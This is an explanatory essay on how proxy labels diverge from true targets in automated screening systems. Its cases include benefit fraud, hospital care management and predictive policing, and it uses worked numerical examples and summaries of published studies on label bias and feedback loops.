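# Proxy targets and ground-truth failures in automated targeting and screening systems

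## Targets, proxies and ground truth

Automated targeting and screening systems pick out a few people, places or records from a large number for attention. Benefit offices use them to choose claims for a fraud check, hospitals to choose patients for extra care, courts to estimate who will reoffend, and armed forces to choose what or whom to strike. The *target* is what the decision-maker wants to find, and in most of these uses the data do not contain it. A hospital database has no column for medical need, and a police database has none for crimes that nobody reported. The system's builders therefore use something observable as a substitute, called a *proxy*.

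Substituting a proxy for the target is often unavoidable and sometimes harmless. It does damage when the two differ, and the damage is hard to notice when the records used to check the system contain the same proxy. People often call these records *ground truth*. Strictly, the term means the facts about the target that a system's output should be checked against, but in a dataset it usually means the label somebody recorded.

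### A benefit office with 1,000 claims

A hypothetical benefit office pays 1,000 claims and wants to find the fraudulent ones. It cannot examine every claim, so it builds a screening system in five steps.

1. The office names its target, fraud. The usual symbol is Y*, with the asterisk as a reminder that nobody observes it directly.
2. It chooses a recorded outcome to stand for fraud: whether a past review of a claim ended with an overpayment on file. This is the *proxy label*, Y.
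3. It fits a statistical model to old claims. From a set of *features*, X, such as declared income, household size and recent changes of address, the model computes a score for how likely an overpayment is.
4. It sets a threshold. A claim whose score passes the threshold gets a *flag*.
5. Someone acts on the flags, by opening an inquiry or stopping a payment.

A proxy can diverge from its target as soon as the target is named, because "fraud" is vague until someone defines it. *Understanding fraud and error* (2015), a primer from the UK's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, defines fraud as people intending to mislead, as distinct from claimants who make genuine mistakes. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays the benefits, uses a different test. Its *Background information* for the 2023–24 statistics counts a case as fraud if the claimant does not meet the conditions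 for the benefit or its rate, can reasonably be expected to be aware of the effect on entitlement, and has the benefit stopped or reduced after the review. This is a sensible rule for reviewers, who cannot observe intent directly, but it also includes claimants who should have known and did not. The department's *Background information and methodology note* warns that its estimates do not measure proven fraud.

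In the hypothetical office, the gap between target and label grows most when the office chooses its label. Overpayments can result from fraud, honest mistakes or officials' errors, and a skilled forger may leave no overpayment on file. Fitting the model then carries over whatever past reviewers looked for and wrote down. The threshold doesn't widen the gap, but it determines how many errors of each type the office will make, and managers normally set it by looking at the label. When a caseworker acts on a flag, they treat a resemblance to old overpayment files as a suspicion of crime. The inquiry may also change how the claimant behaves, and therefore what next year's records contain.

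### Counting the errors

Suppose an all-knowing auditor could sort the 1,000 claims and found 50 fraudulent. The system flags 100 claims, with this result:

| | Fraud | No fraud | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 (true positives) | 70 (false positives) | 100 |
| Not flagged | 20 (false negatives) | 880 (true negatives) | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

A *false positive* is a flagged case that is not a true target, and a *false negative* is a true target that the system does not flag. The *base rate* is the share of true targets in the whole population, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are true targets, here 30 in 100, or 30%.

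These figures can sound good or bad depending on which one is quoted. Of the 100 people the system flags, 30 committed fraud, compared with about five in a random sample of the same size, so it does six times better than chance. It flags only 7.4% of the claimants who committed no fraud (70 of 950), but those 70 people make up 70% of everyone it flags. It is easy to mistake the 7.4% for the share of flagged people who committed no fraud.

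The office cannot draw up that table because it does not know which claims are fraudulent. It can draw up a table based on its label instead. Suppose, generously, that reviewers go through all 1,000 claims. They record an overpayment on 45 of the 50 frauds and on 75 claims that contain an honest mistake.

| The claim in fact | What reviewers record | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
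| Fraud | Overpayment | 28 | 17 | 45 |
| Fraud | Nothing | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Honest mistake | Overpayment | 42 | 33 | 75 |
| Correct claim | Nothing | 28 | 847 | 875 |
| Total | | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 100 flags, 70 are correct according to the label (28 plus 42), but only 30 are correct according to the target. A manager who sees only the label will report that the fraud detector has 70% precision.

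Published figures can be misread in the same way. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that in 2024–25, 20% of the claims reviewed under Targeted Case Review, a British programme for checking claims, were incorrect. This figure is similar to precision for detecting incorrect claims, so it does not mean that one in five reviews found fraud.

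Base rates can rest on proxies too. The UK ministry estimates its rates of fraud and error by reviewing samples of claims, and in 2024–25 the samples covered benefits that make up 87% of spending. According to the National Audit Office's *DWP Report on Accounts 2024-25* (2025), the ministry assumes a rate for any benefit it has never measured, typically the rate for a similar benefit.

### Measurement and prediction

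The gap between 70% and 30% has a general explanation. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, split the building of a predictive model into a measurement step and a prediction step. In the measurement step, developers decide how recorded information will stand for the target:

Ŷ* = F_m(X, Z_r, D, Y)

Here D stands for past decisions, and Z_r for background facts that developers have while they build the model but will not have when it runs. The result, Ŷ*, is a hypothesis about the target. The benefit office used the simplest possible version, Ŷ* = Y: it treated an overpayment on file as fraud. In the prediction step, developers fit a model that gets as close as it can to that hypothesis from the features alone:

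Ŷ = F_p(X)

Developers usually test a model on held-out data, which are old cases set aside before fitting. This is a fair test of F_p because it shows whether the patterns carry over to new cases, but it cannot test F_m, because the held-out cases, like the training cases, contain Y and lack Y*. Nobody can fit F_m to data for the same reason, so it rests on assumptions about how label and target relate. Guerdan and colleagues point out that every predictive model in decision support relies on such assumptions, which often go unstated.

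The "Oracle Test", a thought experiment taken from Chouldechova and colleagues' 2018 work on a child-abuse hotline, is to imagine a model that predicts the label perfectly and consider what problems remain. In the benefit office, the perfect model would flag all 120 claims with a recorded overpayment, of which 45 would be frauds. False negatives would fall from 20 to five, but precision would rise only from 30% to 37.5%, and the number of people wrongly flagged would increase from 70 to 75. Better prediction cannot help those 75, because their claims do have recorded overpayments, which is what the office set the model to predict.

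Researchers have also tended to skip the measurement step. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on people who make decisions with a model's help. In 66 of them, the experimenters treated the label as identical to the target, gave the human and the model the same information, and assumed that decisions do not affect outcomes.

The same paper names five sources of bias that can push a label away from its target:

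- Outcome measurement error is a systematic difference between Y and Y*, as when honest mistakes count as fraud or health spending stands for medical need.
- Intervention effects arise when earlier decisions changed the outcome itself: a caseworker phones a claimant, the claimant corrects the form, and the file then looks as if it had never carried any risk.
- Selective labels are outcomes that exist only for cases that an earlier decision singled out, such as fraud found only on claims that somebody chose to review.
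- Selection bias arises when the claimants' characteristics, recorded or not, steered those earlier decisions, so that the outcome data over- or under-represent some groups.
- Confounding arises when something missing from the data influenced both the earlier decision and the outcome, such as an evasive answer on the telephone; the usual statistical corrections then cannot fully repair the data.

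Measurement error can occur in any screening task. The other four arise only where decisions affect the outcome or whether anyone observes it. This is true of most real deployments, including fraud checks, bail and medical programmes, but of few laboratory tasks.

### Proxy labels, proxy features and recognition errors

Much of the legal and fairness literature uses "proxy" differently, to mean an innocent-looking input that stands in for a characteristic the decision should ignore. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) defines *proxy discrimination* as a model's use of a facially neutral feature as a stand-in for a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. Postcode is the standard example. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, separates two parts of the problem, which are how accurately the feature can recreate the protected characteristic and whether the feature influences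 the model's output. Deleting race from the data removes neither, and several features that look harmless may recreate race in combination.

Tschantz also distinguishes the proxies he studies from proxy labels. In his running example, a parole board wants to release prisoners who will not reoffend but has data only on reconviction. He grants that this substitution could also be called "proxying" but says it is not the kind that concerns him, and he assumes for the sake of argument that everyone accepts reconviction as a reasonable thing to predict.

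Either problem can occur without the other. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank that predicts which applicants will have trouble repaying. The label is sound because it matches what the bank wants to know, but the model relies on a postcode that happens to correlate with racial origin. Conversely, if the benefit office removed every feature that correlates with ethnicity, its label would still mix mistakes with fraud. The two problems can also compound. If people who struggle with the language of the forms make more honest mistakes, the overpayment label will overstate fraud among them more than among others. This is *label choice bias*, a systematic error that arises because the outcome chosen for prediction differs from the target, and differs more for some groups.

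A recognition error can occur without either kind of proxy. On 20 October 2025 a camera system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, mistook a student's bag of Doritos for a gun. Police arrived with guns drawn and detained four teenagers, as CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* reports. The system was meant to detect guns, and whether an object is a gun has one correct answer, which a close look will normally settle. According to the students' lawsuit, which no court had yet decided, three officials looked, recognised the crisps and cancelled the alert within two minutes. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* reports the complaint's further allegation that the principal opened the original alert more than ten minutes later and sent a screenshot to the school's police officer, who passed it on.

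Reviewers can miss an error at first. The vendor's staff had approved the image before forwarding it, and the company maintained that it closely resembled a gun. A well-defined target also doesn't guarantee useful flags. According to The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips*, Maryland's education inspector general found that 99% of the alerts in the county's schools were false positives, which means precision was about 1%. Still, someone with the picture could find and correct the mistake, whereas nobody can tell from an overpayment entry alone whether a claimant meant to deceive.

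### Where labels come from

Labels like the benefit office's are rarely designed to measure the target. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed 15 data scientists in education and healthcare about how they chose an outcome to predict. Most had to make do with existing data. They weighed validity, meaning how well the outcome captured the concept, against how well a model could predict the outcome, how simple it was, what resources it required, and whether it would transfer to other places.

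Interviewees tended to be flexible about validity. Several had hard cut-offs for predictive performance, and one required an AU-ROC of 0.7 before going on with a project. AU-ROC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Nobody reported a comparable cut-off for validity, which can't be reduced to a single number. Another interviewee, who was modelling complications of diabetes, began with a cardiovascular outcome, found it hard to predict, and switched to kidney function. The new outcome was closely related to the kidney markers among the model's inputs, so it was unclear whether the model had found any real signal. The interviewee accepted this because the project only had to demonstrate a method, but would have been stricter in a clinic.

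Some of the work described in the interviews was careful. One data scientist revised the definition of an animal disease with a vet 20 to 30 times, checking it against clinical notes, and stopped when about 10% of cases were still wrong. The sample was small, came from the researchers' own professional networks, and included nobody from policing, benefits or the military. The interviews therefore show how people can come to choose a label because it is convenient, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens.

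Even a label that a person assigns by hand, case by case, is a measurement with error. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow a model from survey research and psychological testing and write the recorded label as

Y = μ + β + ρ + σ

where μ is the true label, β the difficulty of the item, ρ the stable habits of the person labelling it, and σ the noise of the moment. For a fraud reviewer these might be a file with missing payslips, a generally strict attitude, and tiredness at the end of the day.

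Chew and colleagues tried the model on 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had judged whether the second sentence of each pair followed from the first, and two months later they re-examined their own and each other's answers. When the researchers took the consensus as the truth, the odds of a wrong label were about nine times higher for ambiguous items. This probably overstates the difference, because they had derived their marker of ambiguity from the annotation patterns. When they took each annotator's own later verdict as the truth, the differences between items almost disappeared and the differences between annotators became large. The study covered only four people and one task, so it gives little support for a general claim about labelling.

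The distinction behind the experiment does apply to screening. Chew and colleagues think a single shared truth is plausible for tasks such as object recognition, but much less plausible for judgements such as whether a comment is offensive. Telling a gun from crisps is object recognition, while deciding whether a claimant "can reasonably be expected to be aware" of a rule is a judgement. Two competent reviewers may label the same claimant's file differently without either making a mistake.

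## Predicting the wrong outcome

Label choice bias is harder to notice than disagreement between reviewers, because everyone may record the label accurately and the model may predict it well. The best-documented case comes from an American hospital. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm. They had access that outside researchers rarely get to its inputs, its scores, the outcome it predicted, and records of the patients' later health.

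### Health spending as a label for medical need

The algorithm helped choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. These programmes are expensive, so health systems want to give the places to those who would benefit most. Benefit is hard to estimate, so developers predict need instead, assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit the most. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

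Insurance data do not record need, so the manufacturer used total medical spending as its label. The algorithm used one year of insurance claims to predict what each patient would cost in the next year. The claims data included age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and detailed costs, but not race. The hospital in the study automatically put patients forward for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. If they scored above the 55th, it prompted their own doctors to consider the programme.

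Obermeyer and colleagues studied the hospital's primary care patients in certain insurance contracts from 2013 to 2015, a group of 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. They compared the health of Black and White patients with equal scores. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. These counts depend on doctors having diagnosed the conditions, but laboratory and clinic measurements also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Using earlier medical studies, the researchers estimated that the gap in blood pressure corresponded to a 7.6% difference in the risk of death, and the gap in blood sugar to a 30% difference.

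They also simulated a programme without the disparity. Starting at the threshold, they compared a White patient above it with a Black patient below it, and swapped the two if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the threshold were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase measures the size of the gap but is a poor guide to what a better algorithm would select, because the simulation used the patients' actual health, which no algorithm knows in advance, and did not move up sicker White patients who were below the threshold.

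Judged by a simple headcount, the algorithm could wrongly appear to favour Black patients, who made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those automatically put forward.

The reason is that the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Care for a Black patient cost $1,801 less per year than care for a White patient with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than for one with the same specific illnesses. The system spent less on inpatient surgery and specialists for Black patients, and more on emergency visits and dialysis. The study could not establish why. Poverty makes it harder to reach a clinic or take time off work, even for people with insurance. Trust and doctors' behaviour may also matter. In a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors, those who saw a Black doctor were more likely to take up the preventive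 care they were offered.

### Why a check against cost finds nothing

The mechanism is easier to see with invented numbers. Suppose an insurer's records follow the rule

recorded cost = access × need

where need is the care that a patient's health calls for, and access is the fraction of it that the patient gets. Group A has access of 1.0 and group B has access of 0.7. The programme admits anyone whose cost reaches 7.

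| Need | Cost in group A | Cost in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7.0 (admitted) | 4.9 |
| 8 | 8.0 (admitted) | 5.6 |
| 9 | 9.0 (admitted) | 6.3 |
| 10 | 10.0 (admitted) | 7.0 (admitted) |

A patient in group A gets in at a need of 7, and a patient in group B only at a need of 10.

Now let a model predict cost perfectly. A check of accuracy finds no errors in either group. A check of *calibration* asks whether cases with a given score turn out, on average, to have the outcome that the score predicts, and the model passes that as well:

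- average cost at a score of 7: 7 in group A, 7 in group B
- average need at a score of 7: 7 in group A, 10 in group B

Only the second line shows the problem, and nobody can compute it from cost data. The real algorithm behaved similarly. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Obermeyer and colleagues wrote that accurate prediction of costs "necessarily means being racially biased on health."

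Checking the label's overall average doesn't help either. *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions* (Autor 2025), a set of MIT lecture slides, states formally that a label Y can match the true value Y* on average (E[Y] = E[Y*]) while Y − Y* is negative on average for Black patients and positive for White patients. If the two groups in the invented example are equally large and equally ill, dividing every cost by 0.85 makes the label match need on average, but it then overstates need by about 18% in group A and understates it by about 18% in group B.

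An auditor who trusts the label can make matters worse. Suppose the model uses only features that measure need and don't reveal the group. Its best prediction is the average cost at each level of need, which is 0.85 × need, so patients in both groups qualify at a need of about 8.2. The model looks unfair when checked against cost, because patients with a score of 7 cost about 8.2 in group A and 5.8 in group B. Adding group membership as a feature corrects this miscalibration, but it moves the admission points back to a need of 7 for group A and 10 for group B.

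Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, found this pattern in synthetic patient data released by the 2019 study's researchers. They trained a model to predict spending without using race. At equal scores, White patients had higher costs but fewer chronic conditions than Black patients. When they added race to the model, the costs evened out and the gap in chronic conditions widened.

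Mhasawade and colleagues also consider a second label that is a consequence of the target and depends on group membership only through the target. They show theoretically that a model miscalibrated between groups on this label must also be miscalibrated on the target. Apparent calibration on the second label is weaker evidence about the target, because a noisy label can hide a real difference. The method needs at least one unbiased label, and they leave open how to identify a biased label without one. In their health example, they assumed that the count of chronic conditions was unbiased.

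*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) turned the hospital study into a procedure for organisations. It distinguishes models that predict the right target but do so less accurately for some groups from models that predict the wrong target. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen from light absorbed through the skin, have the right target but perform worse for Black patients. Ordinary accuracy checks can detect that fault. The playbook offers no automated check for a wrong target. A person has to write down what the algorithm should predict (the "ideal target"), find out which variable it actually predicts, and compare the two.

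Finding the actual variable can take some effort. In the playbook's worked example, the head of a population health team calls a tool a "risk engine" but cannot name the variable it predicts. The developer's promotional material shows that it predicts next year's healthcare costs. The playbook reports that wrong targets were far more common than missed ones in its authors' work with dozens of organisations. This comparison is based on informed experience, not a count of cases in a representative sample, and researchers known for finding this fault may attract clients who have it.

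### When the features reveal the group

In the invented example, the damage depended on whether the model could tell the groups apart. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested this on seven real datasets that fairness researchers often use, five of tables and two of medical images. In the training data, they changed a fraction of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. They left the test data unchanged so they could see how far the biased labels had moved the model's predictions away from the original labels.

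For each dataset, they used the AU-ROC (where 0.5 is chance) to measure how well the features could predict group membership. They measured unfairness as the gap between groups in the share of truly favourable cases that the model classified as favourable. The table shows four of their eight comparisons.

| Dataset and groups | How well features reveal the group | Gap with no labels changed | Gap with 20% changed | Gap with all changed |
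|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income, men and women) | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| NIH (chest X-rays, men and women) | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Compas (reoffending, White and Black defendants) | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Folktables (employment, White people and others) | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

In the income and X-ray data, where the features almost reveal a person's group, changing a fifth of the labels was enough to widen the gap substantially. In the other two datasets, even the most extreme change made no statistically significant difference. This comparison alone would be weak evidence because datasets differ in many ways, but Ceccon and colleagues also removed the features that most revealed the group from the income data, one at a time, and the effect of the changed labels shrank with each removal.

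Bad labels can do harm even when the gap between groups is small. In the employment data, the model identified fewer favourable cases in the advantaged group as well. When a model cannot distinguish the groups, errors in the labels affect its predictions for both.

The same experiments count against a popular remedy, collecting more training data on the disadvantaged group. Removing that group from the training data changed the gap little in most datasets. When 20% of the group's favourable labels were wrong, leaving it out often produced a slightly smaller gap than including it, although most of these differences were within the noise. Ceccon and colleagues warn against treating the result as an excuse to neglect inclusion, and suggest using scarce, carefully labelled data for testing.

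Two features of the design limit how far the results generalize. The experiments treated each dataset's original labels as correct, which for reoffending means relying on police and court records. They also changed labels at random within a group, whereas real mislabelling tends to vary with factors such as distance from a clinic.

Ceccon and colleagues also propose a way to detect label bias without outside information. It compares how well a model separates favourable from unfavourable cases in each group, because biased labels should make one group harder to sort. The measure rose as they injected bias into nearly every dataset. But it has no threshold for what counts as too much, and it may not distinguish biased labels from real differences between groups. It would also miss the bias in the access example, where a perfect model of cost sorts both groups without error.

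### Labels that are too wide and categories nobody defined

Health spending understates need for one group. Other labels fail because they are too broad, as the benefit office's overpayments were. The UK Department for Work and Pensions would face the same problem if it trained a fraud model on all the incorrect claims that its targeted reviews find, rather than only the fraudulent ones.

Whether such a label is wrong depends on what the office does with a flagged claim. If the office only corrects the payment, it wants to find incorrect claims, and the claimant's intention hardly matters. If it opens a fraud inquiry or stops the payment, the label is too broad. A model can therefore become invalid when managers attach a harsher consequence to its output, even if its code stays the same. The department's own fraud statistics use a narrower label, although it rests on reviewers' judgement.

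A category can also be so vague that there is no label to check. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body in the Trump administration, used a language model to sort the contracts of the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals. A presidential order had required a review of all the contracts within 30 days. According to ProPublica, which obtained the code and the prompts, the engineer Sahil Lavingia told the model to mark anything that wasn't "directly supporting patient care" as "munchable", meaning fit to cancel.

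DOGE's prompt, parts of which appear in Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, made an exception for health IT infrastructure that directly supports patient care. That criterion served the same purpose as a label in a trained model, but nobody had settled what it covered. The tool marked a contract for internet service as cancellable, an example that beSpacific's *Inside the AI Prompts DOGE Used to “Munch” Contracts* quotes from ProPublica. A hospital cannot easily treat patients without an internet connection, but whether the connection supports care "directly" depends on how one reads the word, so even a more capable model would have had to guess.

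The tool also made more ordinary recognition errors, comparable to mistaking crisps for a gun. According to ProPublica's account, as republished by Truthout, it gave more than a thousand contracts a value of $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. Better software or a second look could fix these errors, but neither would establish what "munchable" means.

It is unclear how many contract cancellations the tool caused. It flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reported that about 600 VA contracts had been cancelled by the time of its article. They included contracts for gene sequencing devices used in developing cancer treatments. Lavingia told ProPublica that he had handed over a list for others to decide on, and that nobody terminated a contract "without human review". He also acknowledged mistakes and said he would never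 recommend that anyone run his code and follow its output. VA staff said the process was so opaque that they could not see who made the final decisions.

### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues concluded from the hospital case that "label biases are fixable". Fixing the bias required only predicting a different outcome, with no new statistical method. To test this, they trained three models in the same way on the same patients, again without race, and changed only the outcome. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

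| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models differ by only a few percentage points in the costs and illnesses they capture, but the share of selected patients who are Black nearly doubles from the lowest to the highest. The choice of label therefore affected who received help far more than it affected the usual measures of predictive performance. It also had more effect than the doctors' choices. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had drawn patients at random from those with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

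The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Working with the researchers, the company replaced the label, future cost, with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the disparity, because the rest of the model stayed the same. It is weaker evidence of better care, since the new label included the type of outcome used to judge it, and in 2019 the improved version was still an experiment that the partners hoped to put into use.

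Relabelling also requires agreement about what the model should predict. Cost was a reasonable choice if the programme existed to save money, as it partly did. The model trained on chronic conditions captured a smaller share of future spending than the model trained on cost. Obermeyer and colleagues argue that care management works mainly by preventing sudden deterioration, so avoidable cost is a better label even for an insurer. None of the three labels measures how much a patient would gain from the programme, so using them to select patients still assumes that the sickest gain most.

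The hospital was also a favourable setting. It held diagnoses, blood tests and clinic readings on the same people whose spending it recorded, so a better label was already in the building. Other organisations may have no such alternative, for several reasons:

- Every available record may have passed through the same distorting process, as when arrest and conviction both stand in for offending.
- The target may be something that nobody records, such as a claimant's intention when filling in a form.
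- The organisation may not have decided what it is looking for. The VA tool needed a definition before it could have had a label.

In the first two situations, the organisation can sometimes pay for new measurements. The playbook by Obermeyer and colleagues recommends collecting new data when no existing variable comes close to the ideal target, and suspending the algorithm if nobody can improve it.

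### Changing the features instead

If developers have to keep the label, they can still restrict what the model learns from. The experiments on revealing features suggest this approach, and *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) develops it for written applications. An *embedding* turns a text into a long list of numbers that a model can use as features. The numbers capture much of what the text contains, including information that developers didn't intend to use. A *rubric embedding* replaces them with answers to questions that experts consider relevant, such as the applicant's grade in microeconomics or the strength of a recommendation.

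The researchers used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each one on a scale from 4 to 20, and the researchers treated these scores as the truth. They then created a biased label by adding an average of b points to men's scores and subtracting an average of b points from women's. To measure a model's bias, they used a language model to rewrite each application with male and with female names, pronouns and titles, and took the average difference between the two predicted scores. For ordinary embeddings, their theory and estimates give

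bias = −0.67 + 2b × 0.912

The 2b is the gap deliberately added to the labels. The 0.912 is the change in the estimated probability that an applicant is male when the gender cues change, so the model reproduced about 91% of the added gap. The −0.67 is a slight bias against men that appeared even with the original scores, probably because the embeddings missed some relevant qualities that correlate with gender. With b = 1, the male version of an application would score about 1.2 points higher than the female version. With b = 2.5, the largest value tested, almost no women remained in the top 20%.

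Even with names, pronouns and other obvious cues removed, a model could still identify the applicant's gender from the redacted embeddings with an AU-ROC of 0.81. Averaging the predictions for the male and female versions removed the measured bias by construction, but it selected fewer women and a less academically prepared class than the rubric did.

The researchers and the admissions staff agreed on a rubric of 396 measures, 335 of them about academic record, and a language model scored every application on each. Models trained on these measures showed almost no bias, and the share of women they selected stayed stable as b grew. Ordinary embeddings predicted the biased scores more accurately than the rubric did, but the original scores less accurately. A developer who had only the biased scores and chose the model with the lowest error would have picked the wrong one.

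The test favored the method in two ways. The officers whose scores served as the ground truth also helped write the rubric, so it was likely to contain what they had looked for. The injected bias depended only on gender, which is the form of bias that a rubric without gender can best resist. Isley and colleagues acknowledge that a biased label can still distort the weight a model gives to a legitimate measure. If women do more public service and the label underrates women, the model will learn to undervalue public service.

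The hospital algorithm could have the same problem. A model that used diagnoses and blood tests to predict spending would give two patients with identical results the same score, whatever their race. But if an illness is more common among people who have trouble reaching a doctor, its recorded cost will be low, and the model will score it as minor in every patient who has it.

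## Labels that record only what was looked for

The hospital algorithm had a cost figure for every patient, but many other screening systems learn from selective labels, which exist only where somebody looked. Police arrest a drug dealer if an officer sees the deal or a resident reports it. A child-protection agency can *substantiate* a report of neglect (confirm it with evidence) only if it has looked into the family. These labels reflect both what people did and how closely someone was watching them, so a clean record may mean that a person did nothing wrong or that nobody checked.

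### Missing outcomes and altered outcomes

Let D = 1 if an official selected the case and D = 0 otherwise. When labels are selective, the database contains Y only where D = 1. The office wants to know, for people with features X,

P(Y* = 1 | X)

but a model fitted to its files estimates

P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1)

The recorded rate of rule-breaking can differ from the true rate even if investigators never make a mistake. Suppose 1,000 welfare claimants look identical in the data, and 200 of them are breaking the rules. Neighbours' tips lead investigators to 100 claimants, of whom 50 are breaking the rules. The recorded rate is then 50%, although the true rate is 20%. A model trained on these files can't correct for this, because the neighbours acted on something that isn't among its features, such as a partner's car outside every night. If investigators had chosen their 100 claimants at random,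 they would have found about 20 breaches, and the recorded rate would have been close to the true one.

Many databases hide the problem by counting an unexamined case as a negative one. Someone without a new arrest then appears as someone who did not reoffend. If police never arrest the wrong person, the label is a product:

P(Y = 1 | X) = P(Y* = 1 | X) × P(arrest | Y* = 1, X)

This has the same form as the rule for hospital costs, access × need, with the chance of arrest in place of access.

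*Intervention effects* are a different problem, in which the outcome is on file but the decision has changed it. Statisticians write Y(0) for the outcome if officials do nothing and Y(1) for the outcome if they intervene, and only one of the two can be observed in any case. Suppose 100 children have similar files, and 40 of them would enter foster care if the county did nothing. The county helps all their families, and only 10 of the children enter foster care, so the files show a risk of 10%. A model trained on those files will score similar children as low-risk, and if the county withholds help because of that score, 40% of them will enter foster care. Guerdan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this kind of modelling systematically underestimates risk for the high-risk people who would respond best to help.

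An office that allocates help needs to know Y(0), the outcome without the help, while one that grants an opportunity, such as a loan or release before trial, needs to know Y(1), the outcome if the person gets the opportunity. Random audits can supply outcomes that are missing because nobody looked, but they cannot show how a family would have fared without the help it received. To estimate that, an analyst needs either a comparison group that did not receive the help or assumptions in its place.

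### When old records decide where to look

Selective labels get worse when officials use them to decide where to look next. In this example, districts A and B have identical offending, and officers in either one find one incident for every ten patrols. For some historical reason, the files start with 12 incidents in A and 8 in B. The police run 100 patrols a week. The table shows the files after ten weeks under three rules for dividing the patrols between the districts.

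| Rule | Incidents on file in A | Incidents on file in B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| All patrols go to the district with more incidents | 112 | 8 | 93% |
| Patrols follow each district's share of incidents | 72 | 48 | 60% |
| Patrols split evenly | 62 | 58 | 52% |

If all patrols go to A, its lead over B grows from 4 recorded incidents to 104, and B looks almost free of crime because no patrols go there. If patrols are divided according to each area's share of recorded incidents, the lead still grows, to 24, but A's share stays at 60%. Every new incident is real, so checking the records for accuracy would find no errors.

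Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, added chance to this picture. They studied software that uses past incidents to decide where to send patrols, and modelled it as an urn:

1. The urn holds a red ball for each incident on file in A and a black ball for each one in B.
2. Each day, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back. The officer patrols the district of that colour.
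3. With probability λ, the true crime rate there, the officer finds an incident and adds another ball of the same colour.

The model is generous to the police, since officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go.

If the two districts have equal crime rates, the share of red balls eventually settles at a random value. This value follows a Beta(n_A, n_B) distribution, where n_A and n_B are the starting numbers of red and black balls. With 12 red and 8 black balls, the final share averages 60%, and about two runs in three end between 49% and 71%. With one ball of each colour, every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The share does not run away to one district, but nothing in the process moves it towards the 50% that would reflect their equal crime rates.

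With unequal crime rates there is a runaway. When an officer adds a ball, the chance that it is red is

n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

In Ensign and colleagues' model of predictive policing, police send patrols to districts in proportion to the crime recorded there, and record only the crime that patrols find. The district with the higher crime rate therefore tends to get a growing share of patrols. With crime rates of 10% and 11%, all patrols end up in the 11% district. Ensign and colleagues assume the goal is to allocate patrols in proportion to actual crime, which would give that district 52%.

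That theorem describes a limit that can take a very long time to approach. If each district starts with ten records, then based on the urn's average drift, the 11% district would need about 1.8 million records before it attracted three-quarters of the patrols. A wider gap in crime rates speeds this up, and so does deleting old records, because new ones then carry more weight.

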